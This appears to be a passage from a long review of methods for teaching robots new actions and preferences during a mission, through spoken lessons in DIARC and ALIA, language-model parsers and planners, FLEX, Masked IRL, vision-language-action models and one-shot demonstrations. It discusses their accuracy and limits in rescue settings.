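Matthias Scheutz, who co-authored the medkit experiment, had worked with a different group two years earlier to teach a robot an action by describing it. *Tell me when and why to do it!* (Cantrell, Talamadupula and colleagues, 2012) describes a hypothetical robot that searches the rooms along a hallway but can enter only through open doors. During the search, the operator hears that the building's doors unlatch when the fire alarm goes off, so a push will open them.

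Without a way to teach the robot this, the operator has two poor options. The robot can skip the closed rooms, where people are more likely to still be inside, or someone can shut it down and reprogram it, which takes time and expertise.

The operator gives the robot one sentence that begins "If you are at a closed door and you push it one meter" and ends "you will be in the room". The robot's parser, the program that analyses sentence structure, splits the sentence into a precondition, an action and an effect. Cantrell and colleagues had trained the parser on phrases labelled with these three categories.

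| Part | Words | What the robot stores in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | "you are at a closed door" | The door is closed, and the robot is in the space outside it |
| Action | "you push it one meter" | The robot pushes the door one metre |
| Effect | "you will be in the room" | The robot is in the room behind that door |

The parser alone can't fill in the right-hand column because it can't determine what "it" and "the room" refer to. "It" is easy to resolve because the door is the only object the sentence has mentioned so far. "The room" is harder because "the" indicates a room that the robot should already know about, but the sentence hasn't mentioned one.

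The robot solves this using its background knowledge that every door connects a room with a space outside it. There must therefore be a room behind the door, and this is the room the operator means. By the same fact, being "at" the door means being in the space outside that room.

The robot then passes the action, with its precondition and effect, to the goal manager, the DIARC component that stores procedures. From then on, the operator can order the new action by speech, and the planner can include it in plans.

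Finally, the planner restarts and searches for a completely new plan, because the new action may have made some goals achievable. This is more work than necessary. Cantrell and colleagues point out that adding an action never makes the current plan invalid, so the robot could keep following it while looking for a better one. Removing or changing an action is more complicated, because the current plan may depend on it. The researchers left a more efficient method to future work.

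They demonstrated the whole process on a wheeled robot with a camera and a laser rangefinder. A red box represented the victim, and the operator spoke into a microphone instead of a radio. The robot used its new ability to go through closed doors and look for the box.

### What the sentence doesn't mention

After the robot pushes its way into the room, the door is open. The operator didn't mention this effect, and the robot doesn't store it. Cantrell and colleagues note the gap but don't fix it, because it doesn't affect whether the robot gets into the room.

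Taken literally, the new push action moves a robot from outside to inside and leaves the door closed. If the robot can drive only through open doors, the planner then can't find a way back out. The robot's sensors can correct this once the door is actually open, but not when the planner is working out a plan beforehand. The planner also can't use the push to open a door for someone else, such as a team with a stretcher. In a fire, it doesn't account for the smoke that an open door lets into the hallway.

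The precondition is also incomplete. Pushing works because the alarm has unlatched the doors, but the sentence only requires the door to be closed. In a building without such an alarm system, the robot would still expect a push to open any closed door.

An instructor can fill each gap with another sentence, but only after noticing it. People don't say that a door is open after somebody has pushed it open, because that is obvious to them.

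### Other wordings and untrained users

Cantrell and colleagues had built and tested their system around one carefully worded sentence, so they also tried other versions of it. Changing the conjunctions or the order of the clauses usually caused no problems. However, when the sentence began with "to go into a room", the robot took "it" to mean the room and would have tried to push the room one metre. The researchers expected to fix such errors by giving the robot more detailed knowledge about types of objects.

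They then added the hesitations of normal speech. An "uh" usually did no harm, but in one position it separated "closed" from "door", and the robot lost the condition that it should push only when the door was closed. When the speaker said "push it uh push it one meter", the robot stored two pushes, one of them without a distance.

These errors are worrying because the robot still learned an action each time. If the parser fails completely, the robot can ask the instructor to repeat the sentence, but it has no reason to ask about a lesson that seems complete.

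In a pilot study, the researchers showed diagrams of a robot called Gogol to ten people who didn't know the system. They explained that Gogol could push closed doors open but lacked this information, and asked the participants to tell it how to get into the rooms. The system parsed seven of the ten answers correctly.

Even a correctly parsed answer may not teach the robot what it needs. Only about half of the answers contained anything the robot could treat as a precondition or an effect, and no participant said how far to push or when to stop. "Push the door open" is clear to a person, but the robot needs a distance and has to know that it will end up in the room. Other participants doubted that Gogol could tell a door from a wall. One told it to push on every wall it found, which would take far too long even in an undamaged building.

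Cantrell and colleagues conclude that the system was unlikely to work with completely untrained users, but they don't think this rules it out for rescue work, where operators are trained. That seems reasonable for the operator, but the person who knows about the doors may be a caretaker who has never seen the robot. The operator would then have to rephrase the caretaker's information in a form the system can use. People who already follow strict rules on the radio should find it easy to learn a fixed pattern such as "if this is true and you do this, then that will happen".

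The researchers also suggest that the robot could notice missing information and ask for it, or simulate the new action first to see whether it is likely to work. In the pilot study, the robot would have had reason to ask all ten participants how far to push.

### When the explanation contains an unknown word

A robot can't ask about a word that its speech recogniser has silently replaced with a similar one. Scheutz, Krause and colleagues therefore changed several parts of DIARC so that the robot could notice a new word, use it in a question and learn what it means (*Spoken Instruction-Based One-Shot Object and Action Learning in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, 2017).

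In the demonstration, a person tells the robot to pick up a knife by the handle, but "handle" is not in the robot's vocabulary. The speech recogniser finds no stored word that sounds similar enough, so it saves the sound under the label UT1, for "unknown token 1". The parser infers that UT1 must be a noun because it follows "the", and infers from the rest of the sentence that it refers to part of the knife.

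The robot says "OK" and tries to carry out the instruction. The vision system looks for UT1 but fails because it has no description of it. The robot asks "But what is a handle?", playing back a recording of the person's voice for the last word because it can't pronounce it. The person explains that the handle is the orange part of the knife. When the robot hears the instruction again, it finds the knife, then its orange part, and grasps the knife there.

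Scheutz, Krause and colleagues (2018), in *Recursive Spoken Instruction-Based One-Shot Object and Action Learning*, call this kind of learning recursive because the explanation of an unknown word can itself contain unknown words. For example, an instructor might describe a medkit as a white box with a red cross on it and a handle on top. A robot that doesn't know what a handle is would have to learn that before it could finish learning what a medkit is.

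The demonstration with the knife has only one such level. In a rescue, two or three levels may be too many, because each one adds a question and an answer. If the instructor has to explain what a hinge is while explaining a latch, it is probably better to take over the controls.

The robot also says "OK" too early, before checking whether it can interpret the instruction. It would be better to check for unknown words first, which is possible here because the speech recogniser has already marked one.

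Recognising a new word from a single recording is also fragile. The method compares sounds, so it might treat the same word as a second unknown word if another speaker says it or the same speaker shouts it. The robot also stores later examples of the word, which should help over time. Scheutz and colleagues list more reliable speech recognition among the improvements still needed.

### Teaching an action step by step

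Scheutz and colleagues also taught a robot to do a squat. The instructor announced the lesson and then told the robot to raise its hands, crouch, stand up, and lower its hands. The robot carried out these four instructions one by one. After the instructor said that this was how to do a squat, the robot stored the steps under that name and could repeat them on request.

During such a lesson, DIARC tracks the changes it knows each step causes, such as the new position of the arms. This could reduce the problem of unstated effects. If an instructor guided the robot through its first door step by step, the robot might record that the door is open afterwards, provided it knows that pushing opens a door. It has no such opportunity when it is taught with a single sentence. However, the instructor can give the sentence while the robot is still in the hallway, whereas a lesson by doing takes place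 at the door and carries all the risks of a first attempt.

Both kinds of lesson may also be too narrow or too broad. As Scheutz and colleagues stress, a robot can't learn a general concept from one example. "The orange part of the knife is the handle" is true of this knife, but most handles aren't orange. If somebody points to a mug and names it, the robot can't tell whether a mug has to be that colour without more examples or another explanation.

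Scheutz and colleagues report a success rate of nearly 100% for how often the robot in their two demonstrations could repeat the squat or pick up the knife after the lesson. This figure doesn't measure how often people manage to teach the robot something new.

The researchers argue that testing a sample of lessons would make little sense because the robot's grammar allows infinitely many definitions, just as multiplying a few numbers would not prove a multiplication procedure correct. This is convincing for the logic, which nobody had seriously doubted. The uncertain parts are the speech recogniser, the detectors and the instructor's choice of words, and only trials can measure their error rates. The researchers partly accept this, writing that runs on real robots matter and that the field has no agreed method for evaluating such systems.

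Later work expanded what robots could be taught. Frasca, Oosterveld and colleagues (2018), in *One-Shot Interaction Learning from Natural Language Instruction and Demonstration*, described how a robot can learn actions that involve several agents. Scheutz, Wyss and Peterson (2025), in *Sous Chef?*, used DIARC to teach a team of robots parts of a fast-food restaurant's food-assembly task, which the robots could perform immediately. A restaurant is a fairly closed world with a known set of ingredients and tools, so this result doesn't transfer directly to a damaged building.

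### Teaching rules to ALIA

An instructor may also want to tell the robot how to react to something it might meet later. *Teaching Perception* (Connell, 2019) describes ALIA, an architecture for this purpose. It distinguishes rules, which specify what the robot should conclude, from operators, which specify what it should do. For example, "Orange striped things are tigers" is a rule, and "To find out what something is, check if it is striped" is an operator.

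The instructor can also express how firm a statement is. A word such as "usually" lowers the robot's belief in a conclusion, and "you could" lowers its preference for an action. *Verbal Programming of Robot Behavior* (2019), which covers the same architecture, gives the example "To run away, (you could) drive backward". If the robot knows several ways to run away, it chooses among them at random, with preferred ones more likely. If one fails, it tries another.

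In Connell's demonstration, a small forklift robot drives slowly towards a toy tiger. When the tiger is about 10 centimetres away, a chain of reactions begins:

- An operator tells the robot to find out what any nearby object is.
- Two more operators suggest checking its colour and whether it has stripes.
- The checks show that it is orange and striped, and a rule concludes that it is a tiger.
- A final operator tells the robot to flee from tigers.

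The instructor had earlier explained that fleeing means moving backwards and saying "save me master", so the robot does this.

Two more sentences are enough to teach the robot to react to zebras. One describes a zebra as black, white and striped, and the other is an instruction to stop and beep if a zebra is close.

ALIA's operators suit the way the untrained participants spoke to Gogol. "If you detect a closed door push on it" gives a trigger and a response but no effect, and ALIA doesn't need one. DIARC's planner does, because it searches for actions that lead to a goal. Knowing the effect of a push lets it work out before moving whether pushing will help it reach the injured person, while ALIA mostly reacts to what is in front of it.

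Taught rules can also interfere with each other. Connell describes a robot that looks for stripes only on orange things, which saves time and works for tigers. But the robot doesn't notice a zebra's stripes, so recognising a zebra takes extra work. A rescuer might likewise tell a robot to inspect only large objects closely and later describe a medkit. Even with a perfect description, the robot might never get close enough to see the medkit's cross.

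Rules can also contradict each other outright. According to Connell, the rules people give are often consistent only within a narrow context. ALIA therefore limits its reasoning to two steps, which also prevents endless chains. This limits the effects of a contradiction but doesn't resolve it. For example, if closed doors are safe to push under one rule and warm doors are dangerous under another, the robot still needs a way to decide whether to push a door that is both closed and warm.

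Connell documents the tiger scenario with a video but doesn't report how often it worked or how well other people could teach the robot. His robot accepted only sentences that fit its grammar, which made speech recognition more reliable. For example, it couldn't mishear "pick up the block" as "peacock the block".

### What readable knowledge is good for

A stored lesson in DIARC or ALIA is short enough for a person to check. If the robot has lost the word "closed", anyone who reads the precondition can see that it is missing. A rescuer with only a radio can't read the lesson, but the robot could say it back, "If I am at a door and push it one metre, I will be in the room." Radio operators already repeat important messages this way. This should be feasible because DIARC can turn its logical statements into speech. Repeating the lesson would have exposed all the misunderstandings that Cantrell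 and colleagues found with hesitant speech.

A new lesson also leaves the robot's existing knowledge unchanged, so learning to push doors doesn't make it worse at recognising medkits. Scheutz and colleagues contrast this with neural networks, where new information can alter what the network learned before. They add that robots with the same architecture can pass lessons on to each other.

Teaching a robot a corrected lesson doesn't automatically remove the wrong one, so what the robot has learned becomes inconsistent if its instructors contradict themselves or each other.

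A readable description also doesn't explain how the detectors behind it work. "There is a red cross on a white box" is easy to read, but it doesn't show why the vision system mistook a stain for a cross. A readable action can still be incomplete, like the push that never opens the door. Reading a lesson back helps people notice wrong words more than missing ones.

### Using language models to understand the instructor

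The most obvious weakness of these systems is the parser, which can fail on a sentence that any person would understand. An early version of *VAL* (2023) states that such systems worked only with laboratory users who knew their "idiosyncratic syntax". Large language models handle varied and untidy speech much better, so researchers have tried to combine them with these systems.

*VAL* (Lawley and MacLellan, 2024) uses a language model only for narrow tasks in analyzing a sentence, and leaves the learning to a system that stores its knowledge in readable form. The user can therefore speak more freely, and what the system learns can still be inspected.

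Sarathy, Fawn and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Integration into Robotic Architectures*, compared two ways of adding a language model to DIARC. In one, the model acts as a translator, rewriting the instruction in simple English for the existing parser. In the other, it replaces the parser and produces the logical structure itself.

The researchers started with 300 simple sentences, such as an instruction to put a mug to the left of a banana. They used another language model to rewrite these in different styles, including polite requests, hesitant speech, speech-recognition errors and mid-sentence corrections, which produced more than 22,000 training examples. They then tested each arrangement on about 2,000 new sentences with familiar actions and another 2,000 with actions that had just been added to the robot's abilities and did not occur in the training data.

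| Best share of sentences with the correct action name | Familiar actions | Newly added actions |
|---|---|---|
| Language model replaces the parser | 97.8% | 22.9% |
| Language model translates for the parser | 72.7% | 0% |

With familiar actions, replacing the parser with a language model solved much of the problem that Cantrell and colleagues had met. The researchers had expected the translator to do at least as well, which would have let them keep the old parser, whose steps people can follow. The language model still produces a readable structure, but using it means giving up the ability to trace how the sentence became that structure.

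The column for new actions matters more for learning during a mission. A robot that has just learned to push doors has to recognise that action in the next instruction, however the instructor phrases it. Even the best model identified the right action in fewer than one in four cases. It connected the action with the right objects in only 2.8% of the sentences, compared with 94.3% for familiar actions.

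Sarathy and colleagues found that listing the available actions in the prompt did not help as they had hoped, averaged over all their measures. But when the larger model acted as the parser, the list raised the share of correct action names from 1.7% to 22.9%, so it may be a start.

These results come from Llama-2 models, which are now several generations old. Training them on a fixed set of actions may also have biased them toward those actions, regardless of the prompt. A current model without such training might do much better, but this would need a new test. The researchers see no firm reason to expect a different outcome from larger models, and they left out GPT-4 because it had been far too slow in preliminary tests. They also left learning from instruction to future work, so they supplied the new actions in their experiment themselves instead of teaching them to the robot in conversation.

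In *LLM-Augmented Incremental Language Parsing for Robotic Agents*, Abrams, Oelerich and Scheutz (2025) propose keeping the parser and calling the language model only when something fails. The model then suggests a change to the parser's vocabulary or grammar. This looks well suited to newly learned actions, because the parser would learn the new word and could then use it without the language model. So far, they have shown how the repair works with illustrative examples.

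Other proposals give the language model a larger role:

- Smith and MacLellan (2025), in *L.E.A.R.N*, let it suggest the steps of a task and, if necessary, new basic actions. Their system checks the suggestions and stores them in a readable hierarchy of tasks.
- *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (2025) proposes a cognitive agent that obtains general knowledge from a language model and verifies it before use. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) reports simple first experiments with such a combination, based on the cognitive architecture Soar.
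- *From Language to Action* (2026) puts the language model at the centre of the architecture and tests it in a simulated household, where it receives most of its observations as text.

A related project, *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025), connects DIARC to a model that produces the robot's movements.

Researchers have also worked on instructions that change while the robot is moving. Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues point out that a parser can skip a slip of the tongue, but a robot that has started to act on it may need to undo what it has done. Abrams, Oelerich and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Language Understanding for Online Motion Planning of Robot Manipulators*, had a robot arm adjust its movement while the person was still speaking, and tried this with real people and robots. This may be more useful than a better parser for a rescuer who sees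 the robot push the wrong door.

*Grounded Instruction Understanding with Large Language Models* (Ogbadu, Lukin and Matuszek, 2025) is the work closest to a rescue setting. It studies how language models interpret free-form instructions in urban disaster scenarios, but understanding an instruction is only part of learning from it. There still seems to be no trial in which people who don't know the system teach a robot new actions over a noisy radio and researchers count how many of those actions then work.

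## Teaching through language models and learned policies

A language model can parse instructions for a robot, write its plan, or change what it avoids while it moves. In a vision-language-action model, the same network processes the words and produces the movements. All of these systems handle more varied language than a hand-built parser does, but it is less clear how much they learn from what they are told.

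Following a new instruction with an old skill is useful in a rescue, but it is much easier than acquiring a new skill, and a test of one is weak evidence about the other. A robot that can already push doors open needs no new movement to obey "Shove the grey one next to the stairs", even if it has never heard that sentence. With a sliding door, the robot may understand perfectly that the door moves sideways and still have no movement that opens it.

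### Composing skills the robot already has

*ROS-LLM* (Mower, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework that lets people who can't program instruct a robot through a chat window. Researchers at Huawei Noah's Ark Lab, the Technical University of Darmstadt and ETH Zurich developed the framework and published it in a scientific journal in 2026. It connects a language model to the Robot Operating System (ROS), widely used software that links a robot's sensors, motors and programs.

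The robot starts with a library of basic actions, such as opening the gripper or locating a mug. Experts write the first version of this library and describe in plain language what each action does. Other programs turn sensor readings into text, such as "the gripper is open". The language model receives the library, these observations and the user's request, and outputs a plan. The plan can be a sequence of actions, a structure with branches for different outcomes, or a short Python program. The framework then runs the matching ROS actions.

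Moneycab's *Endlich Klartext für Roboter*, a report on the 2026 publication, gives the example of telling a robot to take a green block and put it on a black shelf. The system splits the sentence into smaller commands and passes them on one at a time. Most of the robots in the tests carried out their commands correctly, according to the report, which gives no success rate.

After each attempt, the user can type a correction, and the language model writes a new plan. Mower and colleagues score the model's choices with this formula:

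score = expected sum over all rounds of −β^τ × (1 + f)

Here, τ is the round number, f is 1 if the plan failed in that round and 0 if it succeeded, and β, which is at most 1, can give later rounds less weight. With β = 1, a plan that works in the first round scores −1. One failure followed by a success scores −2 − 1 = −3, so plans that work sooner score higher.

The framework therefore has to detect whether an action failed, using a rule that a programmer supplies. For example, if the gripper closes completely while grasping, it isn't holding anything. For a door, somebody would have to decide before the mission how the robot should detect a failed push. Mower and colleagues hope that vision-language models will eventually be able to detect such failures.

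A typed correction gives the robot a better plan but doesn't teach it a new movement. The plan exists as text in the conversation, so the robot probably loses it when the conversation ends unless someone saves it. For a sliding door, the language model could write a sensible plan whose most important step is missing from the robot's library of movements.

Other recent systems make the composing more flexible:

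- *Vision-Language-Policy Model for Dynamic Robot Task Planning* (2025) presents a model that changes its plan when the instruction changes during the task. It can also run locally.
- TiPToP, which MIT SQI describes, builds a model of the scene and plans a sequence of actions before the robot moves. It doesn't need thousands of hours of robot demonstrations.
- Flexion Robotics, a Swiss company, has robots practise skills such as opening doors and climbing stairs in simulation. Jacobs, in *A startup taught humanoid robots to retrieve packages, climb stairs*, reports that a higher-level model, trained on videos of people, then decides which skill to use when. In a company demonstration, a humanoid robot fetched and unpacked a package after a single instruction.

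Flexion's approach reduces the need for teaching because the robot arrives with more skills, but it doesn't help when the robot meets a kind of door that nobody simulated.

### Adding a skill to the library

*Lifelong Robot Learning with Human Assisted Language Planners*, a 2023 paper from MIT, presented a planner that could request a skill it lacked. A person then taught the robot the skill, and the planner could reuse it in later tasks.

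Users can also add new skills to Mower and colleagues' framework. They demonstrate an action several times, by remote control or by guiding the arm by hand, and the system trains a controller to imitate it. The robot therefore learns the skill from the demonstrations rather than from language. The controller is added to the library with a description, after which the language model can include it in plans.

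In a rescue, remote control is the more practical way to demonstrate, and the demonstrations can also advance the search. In the earlier example with 12 doors, teleoperation takes 4 minutes per door, so recording the first five as demonstrations takes 20 minutes. The robot handles the other seven in an average of 2.2 minutes each, bringing the search to about 35 minutes. That is slower than the 29 minutes with a spoken lesson but much faster than the 48 minutes of pure teleoperation. The calculation assumes that the robot succeeds 70% of the time and that training takes no time, which is optimistic.

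Vocal Sandbox, a system from Stanford University, combines speech with demonstration. According to Stanford HAI, the robot learns simple and complex skills as it works. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, translates particular verbs and nouns into code, while another component learns movements from a person who guides the arm by hand. A display shows the person what the robot plans to do.

This is on-the-fly learning in the full sense, because the robot can learn a new movement as well as a word for it. However, a person has to stand next to the arm to guide it, and robots are usually sent into damaged buildings because people shouldn't go in.

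### Learning preferences from demonstrations

Sometimes the robot has the skill it needs but uses it badly. It may deliver a bag of medical supplies to a person but drive too close to other injured people on the way. To correct this, the instructor has to change how the robot evaluates possible routes.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's demonstrations to find a reward function, a formula that gives high scores to movements like those the person showed. But many formulas fit the same demonstrations. If somebody carries a cup around a laptop, the robot can't determine whether the person was avoiding the laptop or just staying near the edge of the table.

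*Masked IRL* (2025), which MIT researchers presented at a robotics conference in 2026, uses language models to narrow down the possibilities. MIT AeroAstro compares the method to "show and tell" because the person both demonstrates and explains the task.

One language model makes vague instructions more precise by comparing them with the demonstration. For example, it can expand "stay close" to "stay close to the surface of the table". Another selects the parts of the situation that matter for the instruction, and this selection is the "mask" in the method's name. During training, the system penalises the reward function if its scores depend on anything the mask has excluded. For example, if the instructor leaned on the table during the demonstration, the robot should ignore that.

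The method stores the lesson in the reward function, which is a trained model, so nobody can read the lesson as they would a sentence. VietNamNet's *Mô hình ngôn ngữ lớn giúp robot hiểu những chỉ dẫn* reports that the method needs almost five times fewer demonstrations than earlier methods and identifies unstated preferences up to 15% better. After about 50 demonstrations, a real robot arm could bring a cup to a person without hitting a laptop.

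Fifty demonstrations are few for a trained model, but giving them during a rescue would take a long time. At an assumed 30 seconds each, they would take 25 minutes, plus training time. Masked IRL therefore looks better suited to preparing a robot at the fire station than to teaching it over the radio.

### Correcting the robot with one sentence

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from MIT and New York University, presents a much faster method called FLEX. It also changes how the robot judges its movements, but it splits the judgement into two parts:

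score of a path = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

FLEX uses the person's words to choose features, which are things the robot can measure, such as its distance from the stove. It uses demonstrations to set each feature's weight, which is how much that feature counts.

In one of the researchers' tests, a robot crosses a simulated kitchen. At the start, it considers its distance from the goal and, for no good reason, its distance from the fridge. A person tells it not to burn itself on the stove. GPT-4o, a language model, then edits the list of features in three steps:

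| Step | What the language model does | Features afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Checks whether the existing features cover the correction. If not, it proposes a new one and writes the code to calculate it | Goal, fridge, stove |
| Generalise | Works out the purpose of the correction and widens any feature that serves it | Goal, fridge, heat sources |
| Mask | Goes through the features one by one and removes those that don't matter for the task | Goal, heat sources |

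After the correction, the robot also avoids the kettle, although nobody has mentioned it. The order of the steps matters because the stove has to be on the list before the model can widen that entry to heat sources. Masking comes last so that the model evaluates each feature in its final form.

According to Infobae's *El MIT desarrolló un sistema que permite a los robots entender* (2026), the whole process takes about five seconds. It produces a short list of named features, with a small program for each. A person can read this list, although checking the code takes some expertise.

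The robot still learns from demonstrations how strongly to avoid heat, and FLEX ignores any information about this in the correction. If a person says "Stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX uses the mention of the laptop but not "even further".

The generalise step also depends on the information the robot already has about each object. In the simulation, this is a list of properties. The laptop is rectangular, metal and electronic, and the phone is lightweight, metal and electronic. The language model has to infer that someone worried about spilled coffee cares about electronics, not metal, and it can only choose from the listed properties.

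A rescue robot would have to create such lists from its camera images. If it doesn't recognise a dusty cylinder as a gas bottle, a warning about explosive objects won't make it avoid the cylinder.

### How reliable are FLEX's corrections?

The researchers first tested FLEX against three alternatives on a nine-by-nine grid. All of them used GPT-4o. Scores ranged from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best.

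| Method | Only generalising needed | All three steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Only adds features | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Starts with a complete list and removes features | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Rewrites the whole list at once | 0.72 | 0.78 |

In the last row, the same language model did clearly worse when it had to make all the changes at once, so splitting the job into steps seems to account for much of FLEX's advantage.

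The individual steps still make mistakes. In 105 separate trials, adding went wrong 8.6% of the time, generalising 5.7% and masking 3.8%. If these errors are independent, all three steps are correct in

0.914 × 0.943 × 0.962 = 0.83

or 83% of cases. About one correction in six would then leave the robot with a faulty list. The high scores on the grid suggest that such a mistake often doesn't change the path much, but a small mistake can matter more next to a gas bottle than on a grid.

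The researchers also gave FLEX five corrections in a row while a simulated arm carried coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball. FLEX usually needed one or two corrections to learn what the person wanted, and later corrections didn't undo what it had learned. The other methods got worse as they received more corrections.

This sequence shows that an instructor can't judge what a robot has learned from one good attempt. At one point, a phone lies right next to the laptop. The robot has only learned to avoid the laptop, but its path also happens to avoid the phone, so the person is satisfied. When the laptop disappears in the next step, the robot's behavior shows that it hasn't learned to avoid phones. In a rescue, a robot that has learned to avoid one gas bottle could pass a whole group of them correctly and then drive straight into a single bottle in the next room.

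Twelve people, five of them new to robots, then tried FLEX and two of the other methods. They typed their own corrections, but the researchers had decided beforehand what the robot should avoid and showed them the ideal path. FLEX got the highest average ratings on all five questions. Participants rated it significantly higher than both alternatives at understanding what they wanted, but the differences in ease of use could be due to chance.

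The participants watched only a simulated robot, because some of the other methods produced erratic movements that could have been dangerous. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations from a real arm and found that FLEX still learned the right preferences, but nobody in the study corrected a real robot and then watched it respond.

FLEX also relies on common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but not for unusual ones. If the floor is weaker in the middle of a room, a firefighter may want the robot to stay close to a wall that looks dangerous, and a language model might draw the wrong conclusion from that instruction. A bad score makes the robot less likely to choose a path but doesn't rule it out, so a limit that the robot must never break needs a separate mechanism.

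### From a sentence directly to a movement

A vision-language-action model stores its abilities in the weights of its network and doesn't need a library of skills or a list of features. The robot can react to a new instruction within moments, but the instruction normally leaves the weights unchanged, so the robot keeps nothing for the next time.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Dynin-Robotics*, trained such a model on about 1.33 million recorded robot movements from 48 datasets. The model learned to choose movements, to predict what the camera will see after a movement and what the scene should look like at the end, and to describe a recorded task in words. The researchers then tuned it separately for each area they tested it in.

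On a real robot arm, it succeeded in 78.4% of attempts, averaged over four tasks. According to Ralls in *Picturing the outcome may help robots follow instructions*, the tasks were moving a named fruit, sorting coloured cubes into boxes, stacking four cubes in any order, and stacking them in the order instructed. Physical Intelligence's model π0.5 reached 76.9%, and two Nvidia models reached 73.6% and 73.0%.

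Dynin-Robotics's lead came from the last task, where it succeeded 68.5% of the time, compared with 64.0% for π0.5 and 42.0% for Nvidia's Cosmos Policy, which was the best at the other three tasks. A rescue robot also has to remember a condition from its instruction when someone tells it to check the left-hand rooms first. But a failure rate of almost a third is still high for one arm in one tidy workspace.

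These figures show how well the model follows instructions for tasks it has practised, not whether an instruction can teach it a new one. The same applies to a simulated test in which the researchers replaced "rose" with "the flower linked to gestures of love". A robot that picks the right flower has understood a difficult sentence, but it already knew how to put a flower in a vase.

Performance also drops when conditions change. The model succeeded in 98.1% of attempts on LIBERO, a common set of simulated tasks, but only 73.0% on LIBERO-Plus, a version with altered conditions that the researchers hadn't tuned it for. Dust, darkness and a tilted floor would probably be harder still.

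Lee and colleagues also tested two existing models on two simulated tasks, replacing the instruction with a random string of the same length. The success rate of π0.5 fell more than that of Mimic-Video, a model based on video prediction. A policy that relies mostly on the image can do well in a familiar scene, but is difficult to teach by changing the instruction.

*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) proposes a minimal correction in language for policies whose weights stay frozen. A sentence might well redirect an arm to a different handle, but it is hard to see how it could supply a movement the network has never learned, such as sliding a door sideways.

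### Learning a task from one demonstration

The robot can learn a new movement quickly by copying a single demonstration. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (2025), an Imperial College London study published in *Science Robotics*, describes how researchers taught a robot 1,000 everyday tasks this way. The demonstrations took less than 24 hours in total, or an average of under 90 seconds per task.

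An earlier paper from the same laboratory explains the basic idea. Di Palo and Johns (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Retrieval, Alignment, and Replay in Manipulation*, split each task into three questions:

- What can the robot do with this object? It searches its memory for a suitable demonstration.
- Where should it start? It moves its hand into the right position relative to the object.
- How should it move? It replays the recorded movement.

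The usual alternative, behavioural cloning, trains one network to imitate the whole task. In the 1,000-task study, splitting the task into positioning and interaction was about ten times as data-efficient as learning it whole, given fewer than ten demonstrations per task. Searching for a stored demonstration also worked consistently better than behavioural cloning in both parts. The method worked on new objects if they were similar enough to ones the robot had seen.

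The robot essentially learns a recording that it can adapt to a new position, which makes the method attractive for the building with 12 doors. If the operator opens the first door by remote control in 4 minutes and the robot handles the other 11 in 2.2 minutes each, the search takes about 28 minutes. That is slightly less than with a spoken lesson, because the demonstration also opens a door. The estimate again depends on an assumed success rate of 70%, which nobody has measured for doors in damaged buildings.

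A recorded movement may work on a door of the same type in a different place but fail if the frame has warped and the door needs more force. The recording can't include a condition like the warped frame, which an instructor can describe in a sentence.

### Reading the state of a learned policy

If a learned policy fails at the door, the robot can't explain what went wrong. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* describes an attempt to make such a policy more transparent by connecting OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model, to DIARC. OpenVLA produces the movements, and DIARC receives a running list of readable statements, such as "the robot has grasped the bowl".

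These statements come from inside the network. At every moment, each of OpenVLA's 33 layers contains 4,096 numbers. The researchers trained simple programs called linear probes to work out from these numbers whether a statement is true:

prediction = σ(W × h + b)

Here, h stands for the numbers in one layer, and the probe learns W and b. The function σ turns the result into a value between 0 and 1, where a value near 1 means the statement is probably true.

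The researchers trained two probes on each layer of OpenVLA, one for the objects and one for what the robot was doing. They used recordings of five successful attempts at each of ten simulated tasks, all of which involved putting a black bowl on a plate. The simulator provided the correct answers.

The probes were right more than 90% of the time in most layers, but were considerably less accurate in the first. The results didn't show the pattern the researchers had expected, with information about objects in earlier layers and information about actions in later ones.

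The high accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, as the researchers point out, because every object except two bowls was always in the same place and the destination was always the plate. Accuracy can also be misleading when a statement is rarely true. If it is true only 5% of the time, a probe that always answers "false" is right 95% of the time. The researchers removed only statements that were true less than 1% or more than 99% of the time, so this effect could still inflate the accuracy considerably.

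Training the probes only on successful attempts is a bigger problem for a rescue, because the main purpose of monitoring is to detect failures. It isn't clear whether the probes would detect that the bowl had slipped out of the gripper or just output what usually happens at that point.

So far, DIARC only monitors and can't intervene. It could use the statements to detect contradictions, for example if a bowl seems to be on a plate and in a drawer at the same time.

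The idea is still promising for teaching because an instructor could describe when to push a door and what should happen, as in the closed-door experiment, and leave the movement itself to a learned policy. DIARC would then check whether the door opened. However, somebody must train a probe for every statement in advance, so there is no probe for a new concept, such as "unlatched", that the instructor introduces during the mission.

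### Comparison with teaching by description

Each method stores the lesson in a different form, which largely determines how quickly the robot learns and whether anyone can check the result.

| Method | What the robot gains | Where the lesson is | Time for one lesson | What it needs beforehand | Can a person check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical description in DIARC | An object type or an action built from known parts | Readable statements | One or more sentences | Detectors and basic actions | Yes |
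| Plan by a language model | A new combination of skills | Text or program code | One message | Language model and skill library | The plan, but not the reasons for it |
| FLEX | Different preferences | List of features, code and weights | About 5 seconds, plus demonstrations | Language model and object properties | Mostly |
| Masked IRL | Different preferences | Trained reward model | About 50 demonstrations on a real arm | Language models and training | Hardly |
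| Instruction to a vision-language-action model | Usually nothing lasting | Nowhere, unless someone retrains the model | None for a practised task | Up to millions of recorded movements | No |
| Copying one demonstration | A new movement | Stored recording | Under 90 seconds on average | A demonstrator and a way to match objects | The recording, but not its limits |

Language models clearly recognise a wider range of objects and understand a wider range of wordings. A robot with a pretrained model would probably have found the medkit on the table without asking what it looks like.

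This breadth still depends on data collected before the mission. For an improvised barricade, the instructor may only be able to describe its parts.

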